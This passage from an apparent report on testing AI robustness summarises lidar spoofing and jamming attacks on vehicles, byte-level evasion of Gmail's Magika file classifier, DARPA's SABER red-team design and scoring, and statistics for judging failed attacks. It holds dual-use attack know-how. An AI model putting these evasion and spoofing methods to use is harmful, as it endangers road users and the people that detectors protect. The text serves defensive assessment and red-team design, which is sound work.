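Physical conditions can also make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) studied vehicles that work out their position with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Conventional laser attacks on these vehicles often fail in cities and indoors, where the surroundings have many distinctive features, so a test in an empty car park could overstate the danger in a city. Nagata and colleagues also designed an attack that works much better in such places, so a city test using only the older attacks would understate the danger. They could detect both kinds of attack using the vehicle's own motion sensors.

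The surrounding system usually weakens an attack, as the production cars' memory for signs probably did, but it can also make a single error more serious. If one model decides which safety check an input receives, an attacker who fools that model may avoid the right check.

A model can behave differently in a vehicle because developers often compress it to fit the vehicle's computer, for example by storing each parameter as one of 256 values. This rounding slightly shifts the model's scores. If an altered sign fooled the original model by a margin of 0.02, a shift of 0.05 towards the correct label would make the attack fail on the car. A shift the other way would make some attacks work that had narrowly failed in the laboratory. Rounding can also hide the gradients used to design attacks, so testers should design attacks on both the original and compressed models, and run all of them on the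 vehicle's own hardware.

Finally, attackers differ in persistence. A vandal may give up after two failures, while a test program makes thousands of attempts. But a determined attacker can switch to a method that the testers never tried. Most attacks on lidar use lasers, and a test limited to lasers would have missed the danger shown in *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), which used electromagnetic interference against five commercial sensors. The interference created more than 16,000 false points on one sensor, over five times as many as the paper reports for the best laser attack, and could switch off two of the sensors.

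### Laser attacks on vehicle lidar

A lidar calculates the distance to an object from the time a laser pulse takes to return. The measurements form a cloud of points, which software uses to detect cars and people. An attacker can aim another laser at the sensor to make it record false distances, which can cause the software to detect an object that does not exist or miss a real one.

By 2022 researchers had shown that attacks on lidar could create false objects and hide real ones, but mostly on one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes an attack that added about 200 false points. A nearby car normally produces about 2,000, so the attack relied on a weakness in the detection model, which accepted a much sparser pattern as a car. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes an attack that hid objects by moving their points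 so close to the sensor that it discarded them.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) retested these claims on nine sensors in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, presented in 2024. They found that earlier work had understated the attack on the VLP-16. With better equipment, they added more than 6,000 false points, enough to represent a complete car, so an attacker would no longer need to exploit a weakness in the model.

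In a comparison of seven lidar sensors, researchers could draw a shape of their choice only on the oldest, the VLP-16, so the claim that an attacker can place a chosen object in front of a car held only for that sensor. Newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, known as pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers added these features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, but they also prevent an attacker from predicting the next pulse.

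The 2022 removal method failed on the newer sensors for the same reason. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues replaced it with one that floods the sensor with pulses and scatters an object's points at random. In a physical trial, the new method hid five real cars from a detection model for more than ten seconds, so the broader claim that lasers can hide objects still holds.

In a simulation, a car drove at 40 km/h towards a stationary one. When the attack began 18 to 20 metres away, the car crashed in all ten runs at each distance with three of the four sensors. With the fourth, which had pulse fingerprinting, it never crashed, although the attack had fooled the detection model up to 32% of the time. The car's tracking software probably made up for the missed detections. But ten safe runs are limited evidence. If the true crash rate were 26%, all ten runs would still be safe about 5% of the time.

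The detection model's training data mattered too. On sensors with random pulse timing, attempts to add a false car always fooled a model trained on the nuScenes dataset, but fooled the model from Baidu's Apollo driving software only 10% of the time on average. When the attack removed objects instead, the Apollo model was much less robust than the nuScenes model. An assessor who tested only attacks that add objects would have preferred the Apollo model, even though attacks can make it miss real objects more easily.

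#### Attacks at road speed

In earlier physical tests of lidar spoofing, the target moved at no more than 5 km/h and the attacker was at most 15 metres away. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports tests at up to 60 km/h. On a private road, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof past a pedestrian standing 2 metres from the lane, while roadside equipment tracked the sensor from about 110 metres away. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds.

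The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian. The attack figures come from the runs at 60 km/h. Of the two sensors, only the AT128 has pulse fingerprinting, and the team designed a new attack to overcome it.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, with attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
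| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

For the Horizon, the attack hid the pedestrian almost every time until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. This contradicts the idea that the attack works only on slow vehicles at close range.

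The AT128 results are harder to interpret. At 40 metres and beyond, the attack hid the pedestrian every time. Between 20 and 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the runs show no effect at those distances.

In static tests, the new attack removed at least 96% of the points in the targeted area on both fingerprinting sensors, including the one that had prevented every simulated crash a year earlier. Neither study repeated that simulation with the new attack, so fingerprinting may still prevent some crashes, but it no longer justifies much confidence.

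Sato, Suzuki and colleagues also attacked a small self-driving vehicle that ran the open-source Autoware software and had an older lidar. The vehicle stopped 7 metres from an inflatable car when there was no attack, but hit the car when there was one. They ran this test at 5 km/h to avoid damage. In a test at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that did not exist. Together with the results at 60 km/h, these tests make a crash at road speed plausible, but the researchers have not demonstrated one. They tested on a flat, straight road and did not attack a commercial robotaxi, which may have several lidars, cameras, radar and its own defences.

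The self-driving vehicle used a conventional algorithm to group lidar points into objects, so its crash did not involve a neural network error. The attack corrupts the measurements before any model receives them, so even a perfectly robust model cannot find a pedestrian whose points are missing. An assessor who tests only the model would miss this vulnerability. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) still describes existing defences as insufficient and proposes recovering the scene from the sensor's fuller raw signal.

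### A file classifier inside Gmail

Nobody outside the companies knows how a commercial lidar system would respond to an attack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, by Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), Google staff examined a deployed system, Gmail's malware detection, from the inside. That system is not safety-critical, because a missed virus can do serious damage but rarely injures anyone. The study is useful here because it shows how to trace an error in one neural network through a working system and then fix it.

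Gmail first checks attachments for signs of known malware. It then identifies each file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type. Part of this sorting depends on Magika, a neural network that reads just 1,536 bytes from each file. An attacker who makes Magika mistake a PDF for another type can get the PDF sent to a scanner not designed to find malware in PDFs.

Nasr and colleagues attacked Magika, Google's file-type classifier, by changing only bytes that do not affect how a file works, such as those in comments. Across seven common formats, changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time, and changing more fooled it every time. Their white-box test was realistic because Google had published the model and Gmail used the same parameters, so real attackers also had full access.

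The 90% figure applies only to the classifier. To test Gmail as a whole, the researchers sent one malicious PDF to their own account, with Google's permission. They chose a file that popular antivirus programs did not recognise, and they had to remove ".pdf" from its name because Gmail also appeared to use file extensions to choose a scanner. Gmail delivered the altered file, so the attack can succeed, but one test cannot establish how often it would. Even after delivery, some recipients would be unable or unwilling to open a file without an extension.

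The case partly answers the objection that real attackers choose easier methods than computing gradients, since fooling a published sorting model may well be easier than disguising malware from a specialised scanner. But Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that there are very few known cases of real attackers using gradients to cause harm in a production system.

#### The defence Google deployed

The simplest defence was to retrain the model and keep the new version private. An attacker using one substitute model then succeeded 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, compared with 90% when attacking the model directly. Training more substitutes raised the success rate towards that of a direct attack. Adversarial training helped only against changes no larger than those used in training. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when training used 10-byte changes, and to below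 90% when it used 15-byte changes.

The version Google deployed scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard cipher, because more rounds made the network less accurate. An attacker without the key has to train substitute networks that scramble their inputs differently, and attacks designed on these networks transfer poorly to the deployed one. Even with 512 substitutes and 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

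This is a large improvement, but real attackers are not limited to changing 50 bytes. Nobody looks at a file's bytes to judge whether it seems normal, so a malware author can change thousands, and the new model sometimes fails after many random changes. An attacker who steals the model and key, or who can make enough queries, can also get around the defence. Replacing a leaked key would presumably require retraining the network, because it learned from bytes scrambled with that key.

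The defence may not work for a sign reader. Nasr and colleagues suspect that it succeeds because file types differ so much that a network can still tell them apart after scrambling. The differences between road signs in a photograph may be too subtle to survive scrambling. Their method is easier to apply to other systems, where an assessor can look for a model whose output decides which later checks take place, attack it as an outsider could, and trace the effect through the rest of the system.

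### How rarely researchers report sustained use

Studies of deployed systems are uncommon. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a review since extended to June 2026, examined 289 publications on defences that use generative adversarial networks. In this method, one network is trained to produce artificial data realistic enough that a second network classifies it as real. Defenders use the method, for example, to create extra examples of rare attacks.

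The review placed each publication at one of five levels, according to the most realistic setting in which its developers had tested the defence. At the lowest level, 131 publications reported offline tests on a single dataset. Another 15 reported stronger offline tests, such as repeated runs. Tests under conditions absent from training, such as later data or new attacks, were reported in 108, and 35 reported tests closer to deployment, such as trials on a physical testbed or measurements on representative hardware. None reported testing the defence in sustained operational use.

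These levels describe the setting of the work, not its quality, so a careful offline study can be more informative than a poor trial on real hardware. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues also caution that companies or governments may use such defences without publishing the results. They could not obtain 410 of the 718 reports they sought, and their count of zero covers only the reports they included.

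The review shows that a large body of research can develop without published evidence from operations. It covers only one family of cybersecurity defences, so it cannot show how often developers of cars or aircraft test their defences in use. DARPA judges the operational risks for military AI to be unknown. An assessor who finds no field results for a defence should treat its performance in use as unknown and ask the developers for unpublished evidence.

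### Simulation, test track and field trial

Developers can collect that evidence in three settings:

| Setting | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Crashes at full speed, over thousands of variations, with and without the attack | Whether the attack would be as strong against the real sensor, or effects the simulator leaves out |
| Test track | Whether the attack works on real hardware, at real speed and in real light | Rare failures, unfamiliar places and traffic, or crashes too dangerous to stage |
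| Field trial | How the finished system, its users and its other safeguards behave in normal service | Resistance to attacks that nobody tries, or outcomes too dangerous to provoke |

The main advantage of simulation is scale. *ATLAS* (2026) applies simulated laser attacks to more than 460,000 lidar point clouds from 195 real drives of about 20 seconds each. No team could repeat that many attacks on a road. But the benchmark bases the strength of its attacks on physical experiments, including the new removal method of Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, so it can be only as realistic as those measurements. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues found that an earlier study relied on a guess that greatly overstated how inaccurately an attacker places false points, which made the attack look less successful than it was.

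Track tests supply these measurements, but only in small numbers. Four runs at each speed can reveal an attack that works almost every time, but will probably miss one that works on 1% of approaches. Safety precautions limit the tests further. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues had a person drive at 60 km/h while the lidar only recorded, and let the software drive only at low speed. This precaution was sensible, but it meant that no single test combined high speed, a real attack and a car that acted on what it detected.

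In a field trial, testers can discover safeguards that a laboratory copy would lack, such as Gmail's use of file extensions. But a trial in which nobody tries to deceive the system provides no evidence of how well it resists deception. Testers therefore need to make authorised attacks, and on a public road they can make only those that do not endanger other people.

Developers can combine track tests with simulation by measuring an attack on a track, using the measurements in a simulator to estimate how often it causes a crash, and checking some of the predictions on the track. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues completed the first two steps with stationary sensors. The later collision with the inflatable car agrees with their simulated crashes for the same lidar model, but it is only a partial check because it happened at a much lower speed and with different driving software. If a prediction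 fails on the track, developers should correct the simulator before relying on its results for speeds and situations they cannot test safely.

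## Attacking the whole system under operating conditions

In operational red teaming, a group with permission to attack a system tries to make it fail under the conditions in which people will use it. The group chooses its methods and may combine several. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) expects a red team to imitate a potential adversary and to show both what a successful attack would do and which defences work. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) cites NIST's definition.

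A drone that searches for enemy trucks could face several kinds of test:

- In a *benchmark*, testers run the drone's detector on a fixed set of altered pictures. This makes it easy to compare drones, but NIST points out that real attackers keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to a particular target and its defences.
- In a *penetration test*, specialists look for ways into the drone's radio link or update server, often with the owner's help. They may stop once they are in, without finding out whether the drone can still do its job.
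- In a *demonstration*, engineers show that a certain patch can hide a truck on a field they have prepared. This proves that the attack is possible, but not that an enemy could carry it out.
- A *red team* receives only a goal, such as stopping the drone from finding the truck. It might break into the update server, put a patch on the truck or throw a tarpaulin over it.

Few red teams have attacked both an AI model and the software around it. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, cite a review of 69 papers on conventional cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described scanning the surrounding system or breaking in through ordinary software. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, also complain that the practice has narrowed to finding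 flaws in single models.

Sinha and colleagues add that a system can be vulnerable even if each of its parts is secure, because of how the parts interact. Conversely, suitable controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. Testing the parts separately would miss both possibilities.

### DARPA's SABER programme

In March 2025 DARPA invited bids for SABER, a programme to build a red team for military AI. Its manager, Bastian, told bidders that adversarial attacks on AI had "not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". According to his solicitation, researchers usually start with a copy of the model and full control over its input. An enemy has to obtain the model or attack without it, and then get an altered input to a moving sensor in whatever light and weather there is.

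This premise is too broad as a general claim. Wang, Xie and colleagues had already prevented a production car from detecting stop signs, though only at low speed. The premise is consistent with the public evidence on battlefield systems, which includes no controlled field test of such an attack.

SABER combines four kinds of method:

- physical methods, such as printing a patch on material that resists glare
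- adversarial AI, meaning the search for a pattern or signal that fools the model
- cyber attacks, for example to copy the model or alter its training data
- electronic warfare, which uses directed energy to disturb a sensor

A team can combine attacks, for example by stealing the model before designing an adversarial patch. In an example from Bastian's solicitation, an intruder alters the training data so that the model does worse in one environment but still performs well on test ranges.

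The programme has two exercises. In the first, the red team tries to reduce the average speed of a driverless ground vehicle crossing rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or a strike. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four week-long experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. The team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, which provides a baseline, and new ones from contractors in the other three.

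Under the solicitation, the team will start without passwords, planted backdoors or a copy of the model. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the exercises will compare several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", which could show how much a leaked model helps an attacker. DARPA also plans to test poisoned data, but does not promise that the vehicle's developers will retrain on it, so poisoning a database may have no effect, as might happen in a war.

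In a question in the FAQ, one bidder assumes that the ground vehicle will run RACER, driving software that DARPA (2026) says can work on any ground vehicle. If so, a weakness in the software could affect many vehicles besides the one in the exercise.

No results from either exercise had appeared by early December 2026. The start date expected in the FAQ was November 2025, but BAE Systems received the first reported contract only in February 2026. If the 24-month programme began then, the first exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the second until November 2027. For now, SABER is therefore useful as a design for such exercises but provides no evidence about how well military AI resists attack.

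The design also excludes some attacks on the system. The team may break into a computer to alter the AI's inputs or how it works, but it may not take over the steering directly or attack command posts. These limits keep the programme focused on AI, and the military already has procedures for testing conventional cybersecurity. But an enemy could use the excluded attacks, so a vehicle that did well in SABER would still need a conventional security test.

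### How SABER scores an attack

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness with one number:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights θ_P, θ_T and θ_C add up to 1 and represent how much each quantity matters.

Suppose a vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and an attack slows it to 12, so that P is 0.6. The scaled time is 0.5 and the scaled cost 0.2. With equal weights:

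R = 1 / ((0.6 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3) ≈ 2.3

Some months later the team can slow the vehicle to 8 km/h, which makes P 0.4, and has cut the scaled time to 0.3:

R = 1 / ((0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 3) ≈ 3.3

The score has risen by 44%. DARPA's targets are increases over the baseline of 10% in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine, so this team would have exceeded the last target.

#### Two mistakes in the slides

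A higher R means the attack does more damage, takes less time or costs less, all of which make the system riskier to use. But Bastian's slides describe 1/R as "a proxy measure for operational security risk". In the example, 1/R falls from 0.43 to 0.30 as the attack improves, so by this measure the danger would have decreased. It would make more sense to call 1/R a rough measure of security, because it rises when the attacker has to work harder for less effect. Neither the solicitation's account of the score nor the FAQ mentions 1/R as a measure of risk.

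The slides also define P inconsistently for the drone. They divide its failure rate under attack by its normal success rate, whereas the solicitation's ratio uses the same measure of performance with and without the attack. The table shows the difference for a drone that normally completes 80% of its missions, with the scaled time at 0.5, the scaled cost at 0.2 and equal weights.

| Attack | Missions completed | P in the slides | R in the slides | P in the solicitation | R in the solicitation |
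|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 80% | 0.25 | 3.2 | 1.00 | 1.8 |
| Moderate | 40% | 0.75 | 2.1 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Strong | 20% | 1.00 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 3.2 |

Under the slides' definition, the useless attack gets the highest score, and P can exceed 1, although the solicitation says it lies between 0 and 1. The FAQ does not discuss the drone's measure. The slides are probably wrong, since the solicitation is the formal document and its definition works. Anyone who used the slides' formula would rank attacks on a drone in the wrong order.

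#### Weights and scales

Even the correct formula can score a harmless attack above a damaging one if the weights are poorly chosen. Suppose one attack has no effect on the vehicle but is quick and cheap, with P at 1 and both T and C at 0.1. Another nearly stops the vehicle but is slow and expensive, with P at 0.1, T at 0.9 and C at 0.8. With equal weights, the harmless attack scores 2.5 and the damaging one 1.7. If performance has a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the harmless attack scores 1.2 and the damaging one 4.0. The solicitation allows the weights to differ between the two exercises, so the vehicle's score can't be reliably compared with the drone's.

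A team can also reach the final target without doing more damage. Cutting the scaled time from 0.5 to 0.12 raises R by 41% from its baseline of 2.3, though the vehicle is no slower than before.

How time and cost are scaled matters just as much, and DARPA will decide this after each baseline experiment. If an attack takes five days and the maximum is ten, T is 0.5. If the maximum is 50 days, T is 0.1, and the score in the first example rises from 2.3 to 3.3. The choice of maximum would change the score as much as all the team's progress in the example.

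P also leaves out absolute speed. A vehicle slowed from 40 km/h to 20 and another slowed from 10 to 5 both have a P of 0.5, though the first is still moving at twice the second's original speed. Average speed is also a poor measure of safety. If an attack prevents the vehicle from detecting a person, the vehicle may drive on at full speed and hit them. P would then be close to 1, the same score as an almost harmless attack.

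According to the solicitation, DARPA intends the score to reveal a range of workable trade-offs between damage, time and cost, not a single best attack. Anyone judging the vehicle needs to see those three figures for each attack, because combining them in the formula hides the trade-offs.

### Whether the score measures the system

In the worked example, R rose by 44% because the attackers improved, even though the vehicle stayed the same. Bastian's solicitation acknowledges that the score "more directly measures the performance" of the government team that carries out the attacks, and the FAQ extends this to the whole red team. The score suits a programme whose purpose is to build a good red team. But on its own, a low score could mean either that the system is robust or that the team is weak.

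*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem with the attack success rates that red teams report for generative AI. It treats each rate as an estimate of the probability that attacks of a specified kind will succeed. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and the tests measure those quantities accurately. Comparing a vehicle attacked by people with full knowledge of its model to one attacked by outsiders would be a mistake, like comparing three-year survival under one treatment to two-year survival under another.

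When two vehicles are compared, the same team should attack both, with the same access, time and definition of success. Practice on one vehicle may make the other easier to attack, so two equally skilled teams could attack them in opposite orders.

Practice also makes it harder to test SABER's hypothesis that a team with the newest tools can assess a system more effectively than one without them. By month nine the team will have better tools, but it will also have attacked the same kind of vehicle three times, and either could explain a higher score. A second team that returned each time with only the old tools would help to separate the two effects.

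Reporting the worst result at each level of access and budget would be more useful for a readiness decision. For example, the team might report that it slowed the vehicle by 20% in one week with $5,000 and no copy of the model, and by 70% in two months with a stolen copy. An assessor could then match these results to the attackers in the threat model.

### Benefits and limits of such exercises

The strongest reason to hold these exercises is that they test whether an attacker can complete every step. A red team that steals a model and places a patch on the vehicle's route learns how long each step takes and where the attack can fail. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". SABER will also take account of how an attack affects a human supervisor's decisions, which no test of a model can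 do.

These exercises are expensive. Military Aerospace's *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports SABER contracts of $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin and $3.9 million for BAE Systems. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a third, worth $4 million over two years. The three contracts total $12.6 million for a programme that will attack two systems, excluding the cost of the government's own team. Part of the money pays for a toolkit that later teams can reuse, which should make their exercises less expensive. A small company that makes sign readers could still afford only a much simpler version, perhaps a few specialists with two weeks on a test track.

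The red team will have only about four weeks in total to attack each system. Bidders had to budget for four trips to Seattle and four to West Point, so the team may test each system on only one region's terrain. The team also has to choose between trying new attacks and repeating old ones to see how reliably they work. DARPA told bidders that it heavily emphasizes new and varied attacks, though repeatability matters too. This emphasis is sensible for discovering weaknesses, but it will leave less evidence about how often each attack succeeds.

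A red team's findings also depend on who is in it. DARPA plans to combine specialists from several companies, which makes the team less likely to overlook an attack such as interfering with the lidar. If a red team finds nothing, the assessor should ask what skills it lacked. A second team with a different background might find what the first missed.

A red team can also endanger bystanders and the people testing the vehicle. Cyber red teams agree in advance on rules of engagement, which set out what they may attack and when they must stop. Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI red teams adopt such rules. For a driverless car, the rules might require a closed track, a safety driver and a radio signal that ends the attack at once.

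SABER does only part of what NIST expects of a red team. It will give the vehicle's developers feedback, but improving their defences is outside its scope. If the team finds a serious weakness, someone else has to fix it and test the system again. This may be difficult because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, many known weaknesses in AI have no complete fix, while programmers can often repair ordinary software with a small code change.

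Unfixed weaknesses are also a good reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of a successful attack could help an enemy as long as the vehicle is in service. Participants in the experiments need a security clearance, and DARPA must approve anything they publish. But if DARPA publishes nothing, outsiders cannot check whether the attacks were realistic, and developers of civilian vehicles cannot learn from them. DARPA could publish the rules of each exercise, the number of attempts and the loss of performance at each level of access, while keeping the designs of the attacks secret.

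## How much robustness is enough, and for how long

A red team might report that it slowed a driverless vehicle by 20% after a week's work without a copy of the model. The acceptance criterion, which is the result the vehicle must reach, determines whether that counts as a pass. The assessor should set this criterion before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to choose one that the vehicle happens to meet.

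### From "robust to attack" to a testable claim

According to Owotogbe and colleagues, a robustness claim has to specify the object assessed, the behaviour it must keep, the conditions in which it must do so, and the acceptance criterion. "The sign reader is robust to attack" specifies only the object, and even that is vague, since it could mean the model or everything between the camera and the brakes. A testable version might read:

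- Object: a car with version 3.2 of the sign reader, compressed for the car's computer, and its usual camera, tracker and map
- Behaviour: the car stops at or before the line at a stop sign
- Conditions: an outsider with two weeks, $5,000 and no copy of the model puts printed stickers on up to 10% of the sign; the car approaches at 25 to 35 mph on a dry road, by day or at dusk
- Acceptance criterion: with the most effective design the testers found, they can be 95% confident that the car misses fewer than 1 stop in 100

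Developers must either make separate claims about rain, turned signs and attackers with a stolen model, or list them as exclusions. The verdict can also depend on whether a claim is about the model or the car. In the stop-sign simulations described earlier, one attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames, but the car never ran the stop sign. That result would count against a claim about the model but support one about the car.

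### What a series of failed attacks shows

Suppose testers try an attack n times and it never works. If its true chance of success is p and the tries are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. When n is above about 30, the limit is close to 3/n.

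| Failed attacks in a row | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In the road tests on production cars, an attack that failed in all three runs could still work on up to 63% of approaches.

Testers can also use the formula to plan a test. The claim about the sign reader needs 299 runs without a missed stop, or 473 runs if the testers want to allow one miss. They must choose between these before testing starts, because a team that keeps adding runs until the figures look good will eventually pass a car that should fail.

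These numbers assume independent runs, but 25 drives past the same sign have a lot in common. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses the same problem in tests that try to get harmful answers from AI models, where many prompts are variations on a few templates. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per sign and ρ measures how alike the results for one sign are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

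With 12 signs, 25 runs at each and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 runs then count as about 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3%. If every run at a given sign had the same result, the 300 runs would count as only 12, and the limit would be 22%. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate.

A red team is a more extreme case, because each attempt builds on the last. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts. By the formula, if two separate teams both failed, the success rate per campaign could still be as high as 78%.

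A skilled team's failure to defeat a system can still be useful evidence. Kaur also compares how likely the team would be to fail against an acceptable system and against an unsafe one. Suppose a team can defeat 90% of unsafe sign readers but only 10% of acceptable ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable sign reader as against an unsafe one, so its failure is strong evidence that the sign reader is acceptable. If the team can defeat 85% of the acceptable ones too, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail, and the assessor learns little. To estimate the team's success rate against unsafe systems, an assessor can have it attack a sign reader with a known weakness. Kaur notes that AI laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how often their attacks on them succeed. The rate for acceptable systems is harder to estimate, because someone must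 first establish that a system is acceptable.

### Why the limit covers only the attack tried

If one sticker design fails in all 3,000 trials, its success rate is probably below 0.1%. That result is almost no evidence about other designs. Kaur points out that finding no failures on one set of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate for another set unless there is reason to think the two are alike.

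Testers can estimate how often weather will make a car fail by sampling the conditions in which people drive. Sampling does not work for attacks, because attackers choose them. Suppose 1% of all printable designs fool the car every time and the rest never do. Testers who try 100 designs at random have a 37% chance of seeing no failures. If they tried thousands, they would correctly estimate that a random design has a 1% chance of success, but an attacker who used a simulator to find one of the bad designs could fool the car every time.

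When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they studied and for how long. The formula accounts only for the number of patients or test runs. For a sign reader, thoroughness means how hard the testers searched for a design that fools it.

Testers should therefore look for the strongest design they can find, then measure its success rate in new runs, because a design that did best in a few early trials may have done so by chance. The report should give the effort spent on the search next to the upper limit. It should also give separate limits for conditions the attacker can choose, such as daylight and dusk. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) similarly gives a separate estimate for each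 level of noise in attacks on computer hardware.

### Where to set the pass mark

The simplest pass mark is a minimum robust accuracy. Another team can repeat the measurement, and developers can use it to compare versions. But it does not measure harm, since a car whose model has 60% robust accuracy might always stop when it should or might often fail to. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a doctoral thesis, concludes that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how models perform against real attacks.

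Whether a model passes can also depend on arbitrary choices in the test. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) reports that tests with a single limit on the size of changes are brittle and can make a failed attack look like real robustness. Talluri tested ten RobustBench models under several kinds of limit, and their accuracy was on average 23.5 percentage points lower under the most damaging kind than under the usual limit on each pixel value. With that drop, a model that scored 70.69% in the usual test would score about 47% in the other, so it would pass a 50% threshold only in the usual test.

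A maximum rate of hazardous outcomes, such as 1 missed stop in 100 attacked approaches, is much closer to what matters, but showing that a rate is low takes an enormous number of tests. Kaur shows how to work out the number from how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a company thinks that approving an unsafe car would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and initially considers the car equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. It then needs evidence strong enough to shift the odds by a factor of 100.

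If an unsafe car misses 1% of stops under attack and an acceptable one misses 0.5%, a car must complete 915 independent runs without a miss before that record is 100 times as likely for an acceptable car as for an unsafe one. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it must complete 92,097. At five minutes each, those runs would take about 320 days of testing day and night. A simulator could do them faster, but the result would be only as reliable as its model of the attack.

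The company could instead require a minimum effort, for example that any successful attack take a specialist at least four weeks. This suits systems that nobody knows how to make fully robust. But only the first attacker has to make the effort, because once someone posts a working design online, anyone with a printer can use it.

The effort needed for an attack is also hard to measure, because testers know only how much their own attack took, and that effort falls as tools improve. Meyers found that attackers can often generate adversarial inputs in linear time, so the work grows only in proportion to the size of the task. *Claudini* (2026) describes how AI agents devised more effective attacks on language models than over 30 existing methods, and proposes such attacks as the minimum that any new defence should withstand. A pass mark set in weeks of a specialist's work should therefore specify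 which AI tools the specialist may use.

A structured safety argument, often called a safety case, combines different kinds of evidence. The developers set out step by step why the system is safe enough, give evidence for each step and state the remaining risk. For the sign reader, they might argue that crude stickers do not fool it, that the car still stops at junctions on its map when better stickers do, and that the company can withdraw its cars within an hour. The remaining risk would include new junctions not yet on the map.

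Developers may start from the conclusion and arrange the evidence to fit. A fluent argument can also make several weak pieces of evidence look like a strong case. Kaur suggests calculating the most that each piece could change a reader's confidence, so that an assessor can reject any conclusion stronger than the evidence could support. However, Kaur has not worked out how to combine the pieces and doubts whether the idea would work in real safety cases. An independent assessor is a more practical precaution. Owotogbe and colleagues want audit reports to state who selected and paid the auditor, and whether the auditor helped to build the system.

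For a prototype that could injure people, a sensible approach is a safety argument that sets a maximum hazard rate for each attacker in the threat model. A company might accept only 1 missed stop in 300 under attack by a vandal, because there are many vandals, but 1 in 20 under attack by a group with a stolen model, provided it could detect the theft and withdraw the cars. Testers would need 898 runs without a miss to support the first limit and 59 to support the second. Robust accuracy is still useful for rejecting weak versions before track testing.

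### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Meeting a demanding robustness criterion can make a system worse at its normal job. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* lists a persistent loss of ordinary accuracy among the limitations of adversarial training. The loss averaged 8.5 percentage points in Bunzel's 2026 comparison of image classifiers and was 2 points for Google's file-type classifier after mild adversarial training. The loss may not be inevitable, since Meyers reports that cheap, low-precision hardware improved robustness without reducing accuracy.

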